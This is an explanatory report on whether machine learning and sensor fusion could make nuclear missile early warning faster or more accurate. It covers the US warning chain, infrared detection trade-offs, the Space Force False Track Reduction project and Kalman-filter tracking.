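# AI and Sensor Fusion in Nuclear Early Warning: Effects on Speed and Accuracy

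## How missile warning works

Nuclear early warning is the detection and reporting of a missile attack before the warheads arrive. An early-warning system consists of satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, large radars that pick up missiles in flight, software that turns the readings into reports, and officers who judge the reports and pass them up to the head of state. The warning gives a government some minutes to protect its leaders, disperse its forces or decide on a response. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War. China has a newer system, but much less information about it is public.

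Computers have processed warning data for decades, but armed forces now want to use machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from example data instead of rules that people wrote. Machine learning has become good at finding patterns in images and signals. Whether it would make warning faster or more accurate depends on where in the chain it is used and what already happens there.

Tactical warning is notice that an adversary has launched missiles. Strategic warning is notice, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack, and it rests mostly on intelligence. Attack assessment is the judgement of what the attacker launched, from where and at which targets, together with the level of confidence in that judgement. These are all part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems by which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. Saltini,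 Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list the five functions of NC3 as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management, and cite an estimate that the American NC3 comprises more than 200 separate systems. The warning terms are not always used as defined here. Saltini and colleagues classify launch detection as strategic warning, and American officers say "strategic missile warning" when they mean tactical warning of an attack on North America.

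The fullest public description of the American warning chain is an Instruction issued in September 2011 by Strategic Command, the military command in charge of US nuclear forces. The government released the 111-page document, with deletions, to the Nautilus Institute in 2018. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) goes through it point by point. Hayes, who directs the institute, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced it but thinks the main design still holds.

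### From plume to president

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. While the engines burn, their plume of hot gas is bright in infrared light, so satellites can detect it from very far away. The American satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which succeeded the Defense Support Program and has six satellites in orbit, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver?*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that the United States relies on a small number of expensive satellites about 22,000 miles up. At that height, a satellite orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over one region.

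Their replacement is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR). Space Systems Command, which buys satellites for the US Space Force, says the design can detect dimmer and faster missiles. It also says the first of the high-orbit satellites was complete and available for launch in January 2026. The Pentagon plans to add at least 300 to 500 cheaper satellites in low orbit, followed by a group in medium orbit.

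An infrared satellite detects a rising heat source and shows where it started and roughly which way it is going. A single satellite gives only the direction from itself to the exhaust plume. When a second satellite views the same plume from another angle, software can calculate the plume's position in three dimensions. Strategic Command calls this stereo coverage. For regional warning, it rates an area as fully covered only if two satellites can view all of it.

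Next, radars send out radio pulses and time the echoes, so they detect the missile or warhead itself, whether or not an engine is burning. They cannot detect a missile below the horizon, only once it climbs into their beam. Software uses repeated measurements to compute the object's position and velocity, and from those where it will land. In 2011 the United States had early warning radars at Clear in Alaska and Cape Cod in Massachusetts, upgraded ones at Thule in Greenland (now Pituffik), Beale in California and Fylingdales in England, and an older radar known as PARCS for attack characterization. Because the radars' positions are fixed, an adversary can tell which approaches to avoid. Guillot (2026), in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, told the US Senate that Russia's Sarmat missile is to have a southern route to North America, intended to evade the older radars.

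Separate sensors in space detect nuclear explosions. Their detections come too late to warn of the first warhead, but they can confirm whether a nuclear attack has begun.

Satellites send data through relay stations to a Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado, where software combines the data into event reports. The basic product of such software is a track, a series of detections attributed to one moving object. A false track corresponds to no real missile. Strategic Command divides the work into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. An operator or engineer can adjust the sensitivity of each role. Greater sensitivity produces more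 spurious reports, and according to the Instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

Message handling also involves automatic decisions. Sensors send each message over two routes, a fast one that might not survive an attack and a slow one that should. When both copies arrive, a program recognises the second as a duplicate and discards it so that the system does not count one missile twice.

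Reports then reach the warning centres. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, provides tactical warning and attack assessment to both governments. Hayes describes two parts of this structure. The Missile Warning Center checks events in overseas theatres, and the Missile and Space Domain works out an attack's characteristics, correlates the sources and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander. The commander validates and assesses attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies in their areas. Strategic Command assesses attacks on US spacecraft and takes over for any other command that can no longer perform its role.

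Officers confer by voice as well as by data link. In the 1980s they held routine conferences to look at a missile display, rarer ones to evaluate a possible threat, and, at the highest level, threat assessment conferences. In the record that Hayes reproduces, only six events led to a threat assessment conference. If the warning still looks credible, it goes through the National Military Command Center to the most senior officials and the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president's decision time is the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment to act on it. This time matters most for launch under attack, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands.

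To avoid acting on a mistake, the United States relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physics, usually infrared and radar, should confirm an attack. The same fault is less likely to affect both than to affect two similar sensors. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only once two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Instruction suggests that the first stage of reporting is less strict, because Buckley releases reports from satellite data before radar can confirm them. The second sensor therefore probably determines how seriously commanders take an event, not whether they hear of it.

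### Speed, accuracy and how the military measures them

Strategic Command already makes an explicit trade-off between speed and accuracy, which varies with who is being warned. It requires warning of attacks on North America to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, it follows a doctrine called "assured" warning, which prioritizes the fastest possible report and accepts more false reports because soldiers lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily.

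The two services share satellites and ground stations. Hayes worries that a fault or a wrong setting on the regional side could affect the warning that goes to the president. Regional operators normally have to take two separate actions to release a message, which guards against releasing one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one action.

The Instruction sets out several measures of how well the system performs:

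| What it covers | How Strategic Command rates or defines it |
|---|---|
| Coverage by each type of sensor | Green if the sensors cover at least 75% of the threat area, yellow from 25% to just under 75%, red below 25% |
| Health of a regional warning unit | The worst of three ratings: sensor, processor, communications |
| Outages | A regional unit immediately reports any change in its status that will last more than two minutes |
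| False report | A released report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the release criteria |
| Mission failure | A real missile event that no operator released |
| Double release | One missile reported under two track numbers |
| Mistyping | A real event assigned to the wrong category |

The last four rows define errors in regional warning, but the definitions apply just as well to warning of a nuclear attack. They are useful for judging claims about AI because the errors have different remedies. Better image analysis might reduce false reports and missed missiles. Double releases come from failing to recognise that two sets of detections belong to one object, and mistyping comes from classifying an object incorrectly. A program could reduce one type of error without affecting the others, or could make another type worse.

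The public does not have the two standard figures for a warning system's accuracy: its detection probability, the chance that it reports a missile that is really there, and its false alarm rate, how often it reports one that is not. The Instruction mentions ten measures of effectiveness for regional warning, but the government blacked them out. Hayes thinks they cover matters such as message delay, the time a second type of sensor needs to confirm a detection, and the time left before impact. There is also no current public count of events that the system detects and then dismisses. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles as typical of a quiet shift at Buckley, compared with hundreds a day during recent wars. Without a published baseline, outsiders cannot check a claim that new software has improved American warning by some percentage.

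Hayes also objects to the repeated demand for "unambiguous" information. Real sensor data are usually degraded, and he thinks a system designed on the assumption that they are clear may mislead its users. The objection seems right, and it also applies to any software that reduces uncertain data to a single conclusion.

### Russia and China

Russia's early-warning system belongs to its Air and Space Forces, under the General Staff, according to *Early warning*, a page on analyst Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Its current satellites, called Tundra, follow long elliptical orbits, and analysts believe they can look straight down and detect a missile's plume against the Earth. Soviet satellites watched from an angle at which the setting sun could easily blind them, and Hendrickx, in *EKS*, connects this with the false alarm of September 1983. Russia has launched six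 of a planned ten Tundras since 2015, but outsiders struggle to tell how many work. *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system seems to be down to three* (2025), on Podvig's website, reported that three seemed to be working. That December Podvig put the number at one, against a minimum of four for a working constellation, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). A few days later he revised this, saying four may have been operating in January 2026. If the low count was right, Russia was depending mainly on ground radars, with less warning time and little chance of confirmation by a second kind of sensor, and better software could not have made up for the missing satellites.

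The Chinese system is much harder to describe from public sources. Saltini and colleagues describe Chinese NC3 as a whole as far simpler than its American and Russian counterparts. They add that China can deploy modern technology quickly because it does not have to refit Cold War hardware. China could therefore plausibly adopt machine learning in missile warning sooner than the United States or Russia, but this is not evidence that it has done so.

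### Rule-based software and machine learning

The programs that have long processed warning data are mostly rule-based, meaning they follow thresholds and rules written by people. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts them as a form of AI and says missile early warning relies on them to identify a launch and its trajectory and to send the result to human operators for validation. By that definition, AI is already part of nuclear early warning, but we can learn little from that about modern machine learning.

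Suppose a spot in an infrared image brightens. A simple rule-based program might report a launch if the brightness passes a set level, stays there for several frames, and moves as a climbing rocket would. An engineer chose each of those numbers, and if the program raises a false alarm, an investigator can find the rule responsible. A machine-learning program instead learns from many recordings that people have labelled as launches or something else. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. The program then uses those parameters to classify new images. In deep learning, the dominant form today, the parameters sit in a network of many layers.

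Rule-based systems do badly in situations their writers did not foresee, and SIPRI notes that they need continual updating. A learned model can pick up patterns nobody wrote down, but it depends on its training examples, and its parameters do not show why it gave a particular answer. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, stress that rule-based systems are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A trained network with fixed parameters can also be deterministic, but nuclear planners would lose the ability to read the reasoning and verify it in advance, which Mishra and Reiner say planners have historically put first. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) likewise treats the problems of deep learning as different from, and larger than, those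 of the rule-based models now in use.

It is unclear how much machine learning the American warning chain already contains. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is under way, but their evidence is mostly statements by commanders and agreements between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Neither shows a learned model processing missile warning data. Mishra and Reiner give a closer example, NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Policy is clearer, since Strategic Command promised in 2025 that a human would stay involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning that precedes a launch order, but the promise does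 not specify how much the human has to check.

"Adding AI" to early warning therefore means replacing or supplementing particular programs in a chain that is already partly automatic. Machine learning could enter at six points:

1. Finding launches in infrared images and removing false tracks.
2. Combining the detections of several sensors into one track, a form of data fusion.
3. Identifying the type of missile, its likely target and what it carries.
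4. Managing the networks and software that carry the data between sensors and command centres.
5. Presenting an assessment to the officers who decide whether to believe a warning and pass it on.
6. Searching intelligence, before any launch, for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack.

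## Finding launches and removing false tracks

An infrared warning satellite continuously sends down images in which nearly all the pixels show cloud, sea or ground. Software has to pick out the few that show a rocket. Machine learning could replace the program that finds those pixels, or it could sort the finished tracks into probable missiles and probable false tracks. University researchers have published hundreds of papers on finding the pixels, but most of the public evidence on sorting tracks comes from one US Space Force project.

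### From pixels to a track

Processing usually starts with background subtraction. The program estimates what each pixel would show with no missile present, for instance from nearby pixels or earlier frames, and subtracts that estimate from the real reading. What remains is any missile signal, plus random detector noise and errors in the background estimate. Simple filters of this kind work well over uniform backgrounds but poorly over cluttered ones (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *FeedbackSTS-Det*). More elaborate methods rely on backgrounds being repetitive and targets being few and tiny. They split the image mathematically into a repetitive part and a nearly empty part, which should contain any targets.

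The program then counts each remaining value above a detection threshold as a detection. Noise will sometimes exceed any threshold, so the designer has to choose how often to allow that. Even a very small chance per pixel can produce many false detections across millions of pixels.

An image of 2048 by 2048 pixels has about 4.2 million pixels. If noise alone exceeds the detection threshold once in 100,000 readings, each frame contains about 42 false detections. At one frame a second, that makes 3.6 million a day, far too many for anyone to look at.

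Linking detections across frames gets rid of almost all of them. A real missile appears in frame after frame and moves smoothly, whereas noise comes and goes at random. Suppose the program keeps a detection only if another one follows in the next frame inside a gate of nine pixels, meaning a three-by-three block around the place where the missile should have moved to. The chance that noise puts a detection in the gate is 9 × 0.00001, or 0.00009. If three consecutive frames have to agree, that factor applies twice:

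42 × 0.00009 × 0.00009 × 86,400 frames a day ≈ 0.03 false tracks a day

Random false tracks would appear roughly once a month, compared with more than 300 times a day if the program used only two frames. The rate also depends on how well the program can predict the missile's movement. If it needs a gate of 25 pixels instead of nine, the rate rises to a still very low one every four or five days.

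So a simple rule, with no machine learning, can deal with random noise. But the calculation assumes that noise in one frame is independent of noise in the next, which isn't true of much of what confuses a satellite. Structured clutter, such as a forest fire, a gas flare at an oil field or the sun glinting off a lake, stays bright from one frame to the next, so it can easily pass the three-frame test. In the image sequences used in *Infrared small target detection based on isotropic constraint under complex background* (2020), the main sources of false alarms were cloud edges in the sky scenes, and exposed rocks, roads and artificial structures in the ground scenes.

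Movement helps separate targets from clutter. *Small Aerial Target Detection for Airborne Infrared Detection Systems using LightGBM* (2024) describes a system for aircraft-mounted cameras that first classifies spots in single images and then checks whether they form a trajectory, with strict limits over short stretches and looser ones over long stretches. The second check considerably improved precision, the share of detections that are real, because the clutter did not form smooth, continuous paths. However, *MI-DETR* (2026) cautions that apparent motion does not always come from the target. Clouds drift, and the ground appears to move when the sensor does.

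An engineer can write a rule to ignore a gas flare at a known position, but cloud edges and glint are too varied for a short list of rules to cover. A learned classifier is most useful for these, because it can be trained to use many weak clues at once, such as how fast a spot brightens, how its path curves and how steadily it shines.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

A lower threshold catches fainter missiles but also lets in more noise. The table below shows this tradeoff for the same image, with the same three-frame rule and one frame a second. The target is faint, with a signal five times the standard deviation of the noise (a measure of the noise's typical size), and the noise follows a bell curve.

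| Chance that noise exceeds the threshold, per pixel | False detections per frame | Random false tracks per day | Chance of detecting the target in one frame | Average time to three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,194 | about 29,000 | 97% | 3.2 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 419 | 29 | 90% | 3.7 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 42 | 0.03 | 77% | 5.2 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 | 0.00003 | 60% | 9.2 seconds |

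Lowering the false-detection rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts random false tracks a thousandfold and adds a delay of about a second and a half. Missing the target in a quarter of the frames hardly matters as long as it stays visible for a minute or more. At this stage, therefore, filtering out random noise accurately adds very little delay, and a better detector could save only a few seconds.

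A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the chance of detection against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve. To reduce both misses and false alarms, engineers need a better curve, which requires a better sensor, more frames or a better program. A claim that new software "finds more missiles" therefore means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

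Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, as *LCPNet* (2026) does. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The area is a poor guide for early warning because it covers every threshold, including those that would give operators far too many false detections to handle. A warning system has to work at the end of the curve where false alarms are very rare, and two programs with almost the same area could differ a lot there.

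The benefit of a better curve also depends on the missile. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates what a sensor in geosynchronous orbit, at about 22,000 miles, could detect with a false alarm chance of one in a million. The plume of an intercontinental missile gives a signal about 780,000 times the noise, so the sensor would detect it practically every time. The hot airframe of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, gives a signal only 7.8 times the noise, and the sensor would detect it 99.89% of the time. It would almost never detect an ordinary civilian jet.

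These figures include sensor noise but not clutter, so a real satellite would do worse. Even so, the margin for a large missile is so wide that machine learning can hardly improve detection of its plume once it is in clear view. Machine learning could help more with small or dim missiles, and with telling a bright missile from other bright things. Moving the sensors closer also helps with dim targets. By the same calculation, a satellite in low orbit gets a signal 900 times stronger from the same source, a bigger improvement than any software could plausibly deliver.

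### Research on small, faint targets

The open research is called infrared small target detection, and it is growing very quickly. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 1,035 papers, including 255 from 2025 and 320 from 2026. About 64% of the methods it classifies use deep learning. At least 70% of the publications come from Chinese laboratories, and the most prolific researcher works at China's National University of Defense Technology. China therefore has plenty of people who could build such programs, though these figures don't show that it uses them in missile warning.

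A typical network takes in an image and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a target. A threshold, commonly 0.5, turns these probabilities into detections. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers score the result. The detection probability is the share of real targets that the program finds. A target usually counts as found if the centre of the detected spot lies within three pixels of the true centre. The false alarm rate is the total area of false spots divided by the total area of the images. One large false spot can therefore score worse than several tiny ones, although each tiny spot could start a false track.

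Huang and colleagues offer the most relevant recent test, because one of their two datasets imitates the view from a satellite. IRSatVideo-LEO has 200 sequences with 91,022 images, made by combining real satellite imagery with simulated satellite motion. Their own network, FeedbackSTS-Det, processes ten frames at a time. Its first half passes information forward through the sequence and its second half passes information backward, so that later frames can correct mistakes in earlier ones. To save computing, it links only every second, third or fourth frame. They retrained the competing networks on the same data with the same settings. A selection of the results:

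| Method | Approach | Targets detected | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Hat | Classic filter, single frame | 27.5% | 3.26 |
| 4DISDT | Mathematical decomposition, several frames | 78.2% | 1.81 |
| ACM | Neural network, single frame | 72.9% | 7.33 |
| ResUNet_RFR | Neural network, several frames | 90.8% | 6.02 |
| FeedbackSTS-Det, linking every second frame | Neural network, several frames | 95.3% | 0.55 |
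| FeedbackSTS-Det, linking every fourth frame | Neural network, several frames | 96.5% | 3.07 |

The gain over the classic filter is very large, and the better version of the new network also produces fewer false pixels than the filter. Using several frames also works clearly better than using one. The version of FeedbackSTS-Det that finds slightly more targets produces over five times as many false pixels as the other version, which is the usual trade-off.

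The comparison calls for some caution because people who propose a method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals. DNA-Net, an established network, found under 1% of targets on the satellite dataset but 60% on the second dataset, NUDT-MIRSDT, which consists of real infrared images with artificial disturbances and noise. The low score probably reflects training settings that did not suit the network. The same version of FeedbackSTS-Det produced 0.55 false pixels per million on the satellite images and 14.42 on NUDT-MIRSDT, about 26 times as many.

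False alarm rates also vary widely between single-image benchmarks. *IrisNet* (2025) reports finding 99.37% of targets with 0.367 false pixels per million on NUDT-SIRST, a set of 1,327 images that *Na-IRSTD* (2026) describes as synthetic. On IRSTD-1K, which has 1,000 real images, the same network had 9.641 false pixels per million. At that rate, the 2048 by 2048 image from the earlier example would have about 40 false pixels, nearly the same as the 42 from a plain threshold. They would be harder to remove than the threshold's, because a network's false pixels are likely to sit on structured clutter that is still there in the next frame.

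Part of the difficulty comes from the images themselves. *Seeing Through the Noise* (2025) separates fine detail from the smoother parts of the image and finds that networks need the fine detail to locate small targets, but that it also increases false alarms. Networks that use only the smoother parts produce the fewest false alarms but are worse at finding targets. A network can balance the two better than a fixed filter can, but it can't avoid the tradeoff.

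### How far the research applies to warning satellites

In both the research problem and the satellite's, the basic task is to find a small spot against a complicated background. But the published scores are weak evidence of how an operational system would perform.

Researchers mostly train and test a program on different images from the same dataset. Pang and colleagues find limited generalization across datasets and warn that the usual practice may exaggerate performance. Na-IRSTD includes a harder test, in which the program is trained on the synthetic images and tested on a separate, difficult set. A warning satellite's software would have to generalize further, because it has to work in every season and over every kind of terrain, including places from which nobody has ever launched a missile.

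The targets differ too. In IRSTD-1K, only 18% of targets cover ten pixels or fewer and 36% cover more than 40, according to *It's Not the Target, It's the Background* (2025). A network can use the shape of these larger targets. A plume seen from geosynchronous orbit is more likely to be a featureless point, identified by how its brightness and position change over time. Another benchmark, SIRSTAUG, is closer in target size, with 97% of its targets covering ten pixels or fewer.

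At one frame a second, the 91,022 images in IRSatVideo-LEO amount to about 25 hours. A mistake that happens once a month would probably not appear in a test of that length, but it would matter a great deal to the operators of a warning system that runs all year. Detection scores, on the other hand, may understate how well a program finds missiles. Each missile appears in many frames, so a program that misses 5% of targets in single images may miss fewer than 5% of missiles if those misses are spread thinly over all the sequences. If the misses are concentrated in a few sequences, the program may never find the targets in them.

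Speed is a smaller concern. At one frame a second, a network that needs ten frames would take ten seconds to give its first answer, while the three-frame rule would take about three. Bouwmans and colleagues add that most deep networks still need work before they can run in real time on limited hardware. They conclude that no algorithm can yet handle all the field's main difficulties at once, which they attribute partly to the lack of a single large, realistic dataset.

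The research shows that learned programs can find faint moving targets that older filters miss, often without more false alarms. We can't tell from it how many false tracks a real satellite would produce per day. The military has the data to find out, and the Space Force has published one result.

### The False Track Reduction project

In 2022 Space Systems Command held the first of its annual "Fight Tonight" competitions, in which staff propose improvements that could be ready quickly. Anita McCorvey, whose unit maintains the SBIRS satellites and the older Defense Support Program, won with a proposal called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. It received $3 million from the competition, out of a total budget of $5.4 million. The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the software. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders,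 2023), by a writer for the command's public affairs office, is the most detailed public account.

According to Sodders, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. McCorvey's team expected both real and false tracks to increase as the military added satellites. The software computes dozens of features for each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false in real time. It works on the output of the existing programs without changing them. In a proof of concept with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. The 80% figure applies to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, according to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*.

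An 80% cut would leave 240 false tracks for every real one instead of 1,200, so more than 99.5% of the tracks would still be false. Based on the monthly count, an event would come up about every half hour instead of every six or seven minutes. If each takes an operator 30 seconds to dismiss, which is only a guess, the daily work would fall from nearly two hours to a little over 20 minutes, shared among everyone on duty. This saving is modest on a quiet day, but it would matter much more during a war or once hundreds of new satellites were sending data.

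The two published figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. If 6,500 events a month included 1,200 false ones for every real one, there would be only five or six real events a month, but Hayes says six to 20 missiles are typical of a single quiet shift at Buckley. The two figures probably measure different things, perhaps events that reached an operator in one case and raw tracks in the other, or "real event" has a narrower meaning than "missile". Outsiders can't work out how much time the software would save without knowing which explanation is right.

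#### What "no real event discarded" proves

The more important claim is that the software discarded no real events, because missing a missile could be far worse than wasting half a minute. The more real tracks the test included, the more reassuring this result is.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such cases. If a failure has not happened in *n* independent trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a reminder that zero recorded complications does not mean zero risk. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* real cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *m* gives a value close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30.

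Only real tracks count toward the miss rate, since a false track can't be wrongly discarded. If the test had the same mix as ordinary operations, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, about 83 of the 100,000 tracks were real, and the miss rate could be as high as 3/83, or 3.6%. With 1,000 real tracks the limit would be 0.3%, and with 50,000 it would be 0.006%. The Space Force did not publish the mix. The developers may well have added real launches from their archives, as people often do when one class is rare, and the limit would then be much lower than 3.6%.

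The 3.6% figure is an upper limit on the software's miss rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. But a program that misses one missile in 100 would still have about a 43% chance of getting through a test of 83 real tracks without a miss, so a test of that size could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect program. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the developers would need to test the software on about 30,000 real tracks without a miss.

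The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future cases. Launches of the same missile from the same test range are nearly repeats, so 83 of them may provide much less information than 83 different launches. The score's value as evidence also depends on whether the developers tested the classifier on tracks they had kept out of training, and on how they set its threshold. If they chose the strictest threshold that kept every real track, a perfect score was guaranteed, and the next real track would still have about a 1 in 84 chance of being rejected, even if it came from the same mix of launches.

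In a large attack, errors with a shared cause are more worrying than random ones. If the software discarded each missile independently 3.6% of the time, the chance of it discarding all of ten missiles would be practically zero. But it could discard all ten if they were of an unfamiliar type whose tracks were all misclassified in the same way. An average miss rate from past launches can't rule that out.

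The consequences also depend on whether operators still see the tracks that the software rejects. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, in January 2024 that when a track does not look like a real missile, the system will still "present it to the operator" to make the decision. If operators see every doubtful track, labelled as such, they can catch the software's mistakes, but it saves them less work. The two accounts would be consistent if the program hid the most obvious false tracks and labelled the rest, but neither account describes this.

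#### Whether it entered service

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by the second quarter of its 2025 financial year, which ended in March 2025. C4ISRNET reported that Northrop aimed to deliver it in early 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation of delivery or acceptance, and no published figure for how the software performs on live data. It may have entered service without an announcement, been delayed, or been made unnecessary by newer software.

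A newer ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), is meant to process data from the current satellites and their successors. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's main data processing software for operational use on September 23, 2025, according to Space Operations Command, which operated the warning squadrons. Space Systems Command promised that FORGE would produce more accurate messages but did not mention False Track Reduction.

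SciTec (2025), which wrote the processing software, says it has "AI/ML throughout the stack". If this is accurate, machine learning has been part of live American missile warning since that date. This is firmer evidence than commanders' general statements that they intend to use AI, but it comes from a supplier's press release, in which SciTec does not identify which programs use machine learning or what they do.

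The squadron that first received the software does not have the main responsibility for national warning. Sodders wrote in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* in 2025 that by early 2027 FORGE would support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which performs the continuous "no-fail mission". Starting with a less critical user seems sensible, because operators can compare the new processing with the old before the nation depends on it.

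SciTec mainly advertises greater sensitivity, saying its system detects more and stealthier threats sooner and tracks them for longer. It gives no figures for false tracks. Stengel said in the same C4ISRNET interview that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. With a better classifier, the Space Force can therefore either keep the sensitivity as it is and give operators fewer false tracks, or lower the detection threshold to catch dimmer missiles and accept as many false tracks as before. The second may be the right choice, because Russia and China are developing hypersonic weapons that are harder to track.

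### False tracks and false warnings

In the ratio of 1,200 false alarms to one real event, a "false alarm" is a false track on an operator's screen, not an occasion when the United States believed it was under attack. To become a false warning of attack, it would have to get past the operators, who dismiss almost all false tracks, and then the warning centres and NORAD's commander.

An 80% cut in false tracks therefore does not mean an 80% cut in false warnings. A classifier most easily removes the tracks that look least like missiles, and operators would probably have dismissed most of those anyway. A false track that fools an experienced officer has a plausible speed, path and brightness. The classifier uses the same features, so such a track is more likely than most to be among the 20% that remain. Some faults also arise later in the chain, in the messages or displays, where filtering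 satellite tracks has no effect.

Removing false tracks could still help indirectly, by giving operators more time for doubtful ones and perhaps making them less inclined to dismiss a real launch as another nuisance. The proof of concept did not address this because it tested only the software, on recorded tracks. The Space Force could find out by counting how often operators released false reports and how often they failed to report a real missile, before and after installation. It has not published either count.

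## Combining sensors into one track

Each track that remains after filtering still comes from one kind of sensor. An infrared satellite loses sight of a missile when the missile's engines burn out, and a radar may not detect it until many minutes later. Fusion software has to work out that both sensors detected the same missile, then estimate its position and course more accurately than either sensor could alone. Most of the mathematics for this is decades old. Machine learning can replace parts of it, with mixed results so far.

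### The steps of fusion

Fusion software typically does five things:

1. Convert all the data to the same clock and the same coordinates.
2. Predict where each existing track should be at the time of a new detection.
3. Decide which detection belongs to which track, which engineers call data association.
4. Update the track's estimated position and velocity using that detection.
5. Merge tracks that different sensors have produced for the same missile.

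Small timing and pointing errors in the first step cause large position errors. An intercontinental missile travels at about 7 km a second, so if two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, their positions for it will differ by about 700 metres. A satellite about 35,000 km up and pointed a hundredth of a degree off will misplace a plume by about 6 km. *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications* (2025) warns of the same timing problem for any fast-moving platform.

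Data can also arrive late or out of order. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) describes a common remedy, in which the software stores its past estimates. When a late measurement arrives, the software returns to the estimate from just before the measurement was taken, adds the measurement and recalculates its estimates up to the present.

Prediction is hardest in the gap between burnout and the first radar contact, when the software has no new data to correct its estimate. If the estimated speed at burnout is wrong by 20 metres a second, the predicted position will be off by roughly 10 km after eight minutes of coasting. *On BMD Target Tracking* (2014), a paper on ballistic missile defence, notes that long gaps like this may require more exact filtering.

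### The Kalman filter

Most tracking software updates its estimates with some version of the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. The filter stores an estimate, such as the missile's position, and its variance, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. It predicts the next position and increases the variance, because a prediction is less certain than the estimate it came from. When a measurement arrives, the filter averages it with the prediction, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance.

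In one dimension, let P be the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. The update is:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

The Kalman gain, K, is how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the measurement, as a fraction of the distance between them. Suppose satellite data predict that a missile is 4,000 km from its launch site, with an error of 10 km, and a radar with an error of 5 km measures 4,012 km. The variances are 100 and 25, so K is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. The new estimate is 4,009.6 km and its variance is 20, so its error is about 4.5 km.

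The combined position estimate is only about 10% more accurate than the radar's own, because the satellite measures position much less accurately. The satellite is valuable mainly because it detects the missile much earlier and through a different physical effect.

Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* that no method has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter if the motion follows linear equations and the noise follows a bell curve. A neural network could at best equal the filter under those conditions, but real missiles and sensors only approximate them. Engineers have variants for curved motion, but *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) warns that the usual filter also assumes each measurement's noise is independent of the rest. When that assumption is wrong, the estimate can drift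 away from the target altogether.

### Matching detections to tracks

The filter can only update a track after the software has chosen a detection for it. The nearest detection is not always the right one, because some predictions are much less certain than others. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance. In one dimension it is the squared gap between prediction and measurement, divided by the sum of their variances, P + R.

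Suppose a radar detection has an error of 5 km. It lies 12 km from the predicted position of track A, which is accurate to 2 km, and 20 km from that of track B, which is accurate to 15 km. Track A's score is 144/29, or about 5.0, and track B's is 400/250, or 1.6. Track B is the better match because its score is lower, even though it is farther away.

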